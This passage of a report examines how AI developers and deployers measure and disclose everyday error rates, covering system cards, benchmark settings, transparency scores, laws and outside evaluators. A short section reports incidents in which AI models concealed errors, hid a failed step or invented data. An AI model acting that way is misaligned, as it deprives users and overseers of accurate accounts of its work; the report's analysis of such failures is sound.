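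Cost is a bigger obstacle for small organisations. The tenants' advice office will never collect 3,000 court letters, and the International Network accepts that no one has settled which tests evaluators with few resources should prioritise. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the requirements should grow with the system's autonomy. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is not an acceptable autonomous system. The advice office can make do with a small test as long as an adviser checks every date.

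### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do harm. A clinic that waits a year for more evidence gives up a year of any benefit, such as the fall in diagnostic errors with AI Consult in Nairobi. The harm from withholding a good system is easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when a patient goes without a warning the system would have given.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the system is to help. Suppose the hospitals now miss 100 dangerous interactions a year. The assistant might cut this to 60, or it might raise it to 160 because pharmacists check less carefully. Over six months, immediate release would then prevent 20 misses or cause 30. If q is the probability that the assistant helps, releasing it at once is better on average when

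20 · q > 30 · (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 60%. A good result on the 4,700 cases would raise q, though not to certainty, because the case tests don't involve pharmacists.

The hospitals can introduce the assistant ward by ward in random order, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. Some patients benefit early if it works, fewer suffer than in a full release if it doesn't, and the wards still waiting serve as the comparison.

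The argument against delaying deployment is strongest where current practice is worst. A rural clinic without a pharmacist or drug-interaction software may miss most dangerous drug combinations. An assistant that misses 1 in 100 would fail the hospitals' test, but it could still prevent many injuries at such a clinic if someone there can act on its warnings.

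## What should developers and deployers disclose?

The advice office and the hospitals had to run their own tests because nobody had published figures for their uses. Developers test their models at length before release and publish many of the results. Their first standard documents were short and meant to help people choose a model. Today's documents are much longer, but little of the text covers how often ordinary answers are wrong.

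### From model cards to system cards

In 2018 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that any trained model come with a standard document called a model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) argued that these cards would let users compare models before choosing one, including how well each worked for different groups of people. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine parts. Seven describe the model, its purpose, the groups and conditions that may affect its results, the measures used to test it, the test data, the training data and its scores. The last two cover ethical questions and the authors' warnings and advice. The card was meant to fit on a page or two. One of the paper's two examples was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

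*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that Mitchell's team recognized that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Authors also often leave out the information buyers need most. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found that authors filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so the commercial reward for writing a good one is modest.

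Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which cover the product's safeguards as well as the model. These documents have become long. The list of corrections in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 refers to a section 8.17.9, and a LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called it "Another Giant System Card".

Much of the added length concerns dangerous abilities. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with the seven most important points about the launch's safety, such as the model's hacking ability and its resistance to misuse. None of the seven is about factual accuracy. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also starts with weapons, automated AI research and cyberattacks. This order suits a document about public safety, but a pharmacist looking for an error rate has to read much further.

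### What two cards report about errors

OpenAI tested for hallucinations using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It ran newer models on the same conversations and recorded whether the reply contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the later GPT-6.1 Terra, lists this as its only hallucination test.

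OpenAI warns that these user-flagged conversations are unusually prone to error, so the test can show that one model is better than another but not how often either is wrong in everyday use. The comparison may also favor the newer model. If some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, selecting those conversations puts that model at a disadvantage, much as Humanity's Last Exam disadvantages the models used to filter its questions. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test leaves out the most convincing ones.

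Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on questions the model had to answer from memory, it abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Artificial Analysis found a similar shift between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which makes the result more credible.

Reporting right, wrong and missing answers separately is useful, but a buyer also needs the counts. Suppose the older model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the newer one gets 63 right and 24 wrong. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives net scores of 40 and 39. If a hospital deducts three points instead, the scores are 0 and −9, and it should keep the older model.

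Neither kind of result can show calibration, because neither compares the model's confidence with its accuracy. They also can't show whether a model that answers a question correctly once would do so again. OpenAI does measure repeated success when it tests resistance to attack. In one test, a model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, as in pass^k. In another, by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that can report results over repeated attempts for attacks could also report them for medical facts.

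### Scores that depend on the settings

The cards do better on test conditions. OpenAI explains, for instance, that its health benchmark tends to reward long answers, so it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with an average answer of 3,185 characters, and the adjusted score is

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 64.7

Anyone who prefers the unadjusted score can use it, since the card gives both.

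Reasoning effort is a bigger problem for buyers. OpenAI says in *GPT 5 6 August Updates* that it tests safety at the lowest effort settings, because most people use them, and tests abilities at maximum effort to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible for OpenAI's purposes, but a customer who runs the model at low effort can't infer its accuracy from a score at maximum effort.

The launch post for GPT-6 Astra reports the model's best score across effort settings. Picking the highest of several scores tends to inflate the result by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% at each of five settings, and a developer tests each setting on a different set of 500 questions. The highest of the five scores will average about 82%. The increase would be smaller if every setting were tested on the same questions.

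Other choices can matter far more. In Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of supporting tools and 63% with the standard set. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. Together, the models scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the score was 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. The first figure applies to customers who have Opus 4.8 as a backup, and the second to those who don't.

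Published figures can also change without notice. Forlini compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch post and found the model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release, then back to 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Not every change favoured OpenAI's models. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card omits the number of test items. With 500 items, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and with 10,000 items about 0.4. Without the number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% was noise.

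Developers document corrections better in system cards. OpenAI gave the date of its change to GPT-6 Astra's health scores and explained that a test had been misconfigured. Anthropic listed its corrections two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, including one to the effort level at which the model had done best on a simulated business task.

### How much developers disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what a company discloses about building a model, the model itself and its use afterwards.

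| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 40.69 |

According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), this reverses the progress of 2024. The two years' scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added indicators and several companies. IBM scored highest, with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they sign contracts. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

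Companies that wrote their own reports for the index and engaged more with its staff scored higher, so the score partly measures effort. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a developer earns the point for publishing an evaluation whether the model did well or badly.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on advanced AI concern catastrophes. The main exception is the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

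| Rule | Applies from | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Everyday accuracy and safe use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Documentation; severe risks for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risk |
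| US voluntary framework | 2026, by agreement | Government access before release |

The Act's high-risk rules require disclosures close to what the hospitals need. A provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe circumstances that could lower the accuracy, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and the measures that let people oversee the system.

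The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act cover fewer uses than their name suggests. The listed uses include emergency triage of patients and tools that help judges research the law. The list doesn't include a law firm's research tool or the advice office's program for reading court letters. As passed in 2024, the Act covered medical devices under its rules for regulated products.

The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, to tell companies that build on a model enough to understand its abilities and limits. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers a way to comply and includes a standard documentation form. Developers give the form to regulators and those companies on request, but don't have to publish it. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

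California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to release a report with each new frontier model. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. If a model gave wrong doses to a thousand patients, one at a time, the harm would not meet that definition. New York's act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

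The US federal framework, which follows from a June 2026 executive order, gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It gives anyone else little information. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release the framework's details.

Regulators can already challenge accuracy claims under ordinary consumer law. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably wrong, which the company denied. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain what such metrics mean and how it calculates them. To support the claim with 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and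 find no severe errors.

### Outside evaluators

A published figure deserves more trust if someone other than the seller can check it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

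Readers can allow for a redaction if the report marks it. A delay in publishing is harder to allow for, because developers replace models every few months and a late report may describe a model that customers no longer use.

So far, special-access arrangements mostly serve the same concerns as the laws. For example, just before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research (linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models*, 2026). Measuring everyday error rates depends less on special access, because groups such as Artificial Analysis and Full Fact can do it from outside. But only someone with inside access can search the training data for leaked test questions or count how often real users report a wrong answer.

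### Incident reports and liability

Tests before release miss some failures, so developers and deployers should also report what goes wrong afterwards. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had concealed errors or invented data. The company also explained how it would handle later cases. A system card can't replace such reports. A hospital that reads how a model hid a failed step can add that situation to its own tests.

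But six cases don't give a rate. The developer chooses what to publish, and the number of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of uses, as with the self-driving cars in California. A company that looks harder for failures will also report more of them.

Two early rulings suggest that the legal consequences of a false answer depend heavily on who gave it and to whom. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The airline argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. A Canadian tribunal found that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

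ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors were prominent and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. These general warnings helped OpenAI in court, but similar ones would do much less for a patient who acts on a wrong dose.

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence to someone who claims that a defective product injured them, and must presume the product was defective if the company fails to comply. Companies that have kept records of tests and versions will find it easier to defend themselves.

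### Do warnings and accuracy figures produce justified trust?

Disclosure helps only if it leads people to rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes can't do this by itself. It is the same under every answer, so, like a confidence score with no discrimination, it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of both. A warning makes them more cautious, and they accept 70% of both. They then accept 14 wrong answers instead of 18, but only 56 right ones instead of 72.

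In a 2024 experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions with advice from a language model. They tested three interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. These reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally failed to improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model, because people also rejected correct advice.

A warning attached to a particular answer can work better. In another 2024 study, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool began uncertain answers with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on the model expressing doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong, which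 overconfident models often fail to do.

Accuracy figures also influence users. In a 2019 experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, people followed a model's predictions more when they were told it was more accurate, though the effect changed once they had seen how the model performed. This is reassuring when feedback comes quickly, but a patient may never learn that an answer was wrong, so a misleading figure could keep influencing them indefinitely.

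In these experiments, members of the public made quick decisions, but a hospital's buyers have months to study a document and can refuse to sign a contract. So the main argument for detailed disclosure is that it lets such buyers, regulators and researchers act on behalf of everyone else.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

The hospitals' hypothetical drug-interaction assistant shows what those readers need. The developer can fill in some of these fields for the model alone, but only the company or hospital that assembles the final system can complete them.

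| Field | What to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Model version, instructions, search tools and provider | Version 3.2 with the March drug database |
| Intended use | Users, conditions and excluded uses | Adult inpatients; a pharmacist makes the decision |
| Test cases | Number, origin, method of selection and check for leaks | 4,700 unpublished lists with a dangerous interaction |
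| Results | Right, wrong and declined, as counts | 4,512 correct warnings, 187 referrals, 1 miss |
| False alarms | Rate at the frequency found in real work | 1 in 6 warnings |
| Confidence | Calibration and discrimination | Right 84% of the time at 90% confidence; AUROC 0.71 |
| Repeats | Share of cases right on every run | 285 of 300 lists over ten runs |
| Settings | Those that customers get, including reasoning effort | Low effort, no web search |
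| Grading | Who or what scored the answers, and how often it was wrong | A model that caught 240 of 300 planted errors |
| Use by people | Errors with and without the system | 6 and 9 misses per 1,000 dangerous lists |
| Incidents | Known failures and the number of uses | 4 misses in 210,000 lists |
| Changes | Dated log that keeps the old figures | False-alarm rate corrected on 3 May |
| Independence | Who tested, who paid and who could edit the report | A university; the seller could delay publication by 30 days |

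The rows protect against different mistakes. The grading row shows that the grader overlooks one planted error in five, so there may have been another miss besides the one found in 4,700 cases. The incidents row may also look better than it should, because nobody notices when the assistant fails to give a warning.

Patients and tenants don't need the table. For the advice office's tenants, a sentence on each letter saying who drafted it and who checked the date would be enough.

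### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Rivals could learn a great deal from a description of a model's training data or design, but very little from its error rate on drug interactions, so protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold that rate. Security is sometimes a better reason for withholding information, since a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard helps attackers.

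Gaming is harder to deal with. Once buyers compare a particular figure, developers have a reason to improve it any way they can, including rerunning a test under different conditions until it comes out well. Forlini reports that people in the industry call this "benchmaxxing". A developer can limit contamination by publishing only a sample of its test questions, as Artificial Analysis does. Fixed rules for the settings would leave less room for choosing the best run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should also say what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

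Detailed disclosure also takes time to write and read. IBM can document a model for a hundred indicators, but a small clinic that adapts an open model may have no one to do this work. Requirements that grow with the possible harm would help, and the clinic could reuse the developer's figures for everything it hasn't changed. Buyers can also miss a crucial limitation in a model card with hundreds of sections.

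Companies can also lose sales by being candid. If one company reports that its assistant misses 1 dangerous interaction in 500 and its competitor reports nothing, some buyers will choose the competitor. Companies will be least willing to volunteer the figures that buyers most need, unless large customers insist on them or the law requires every company to disclose them.
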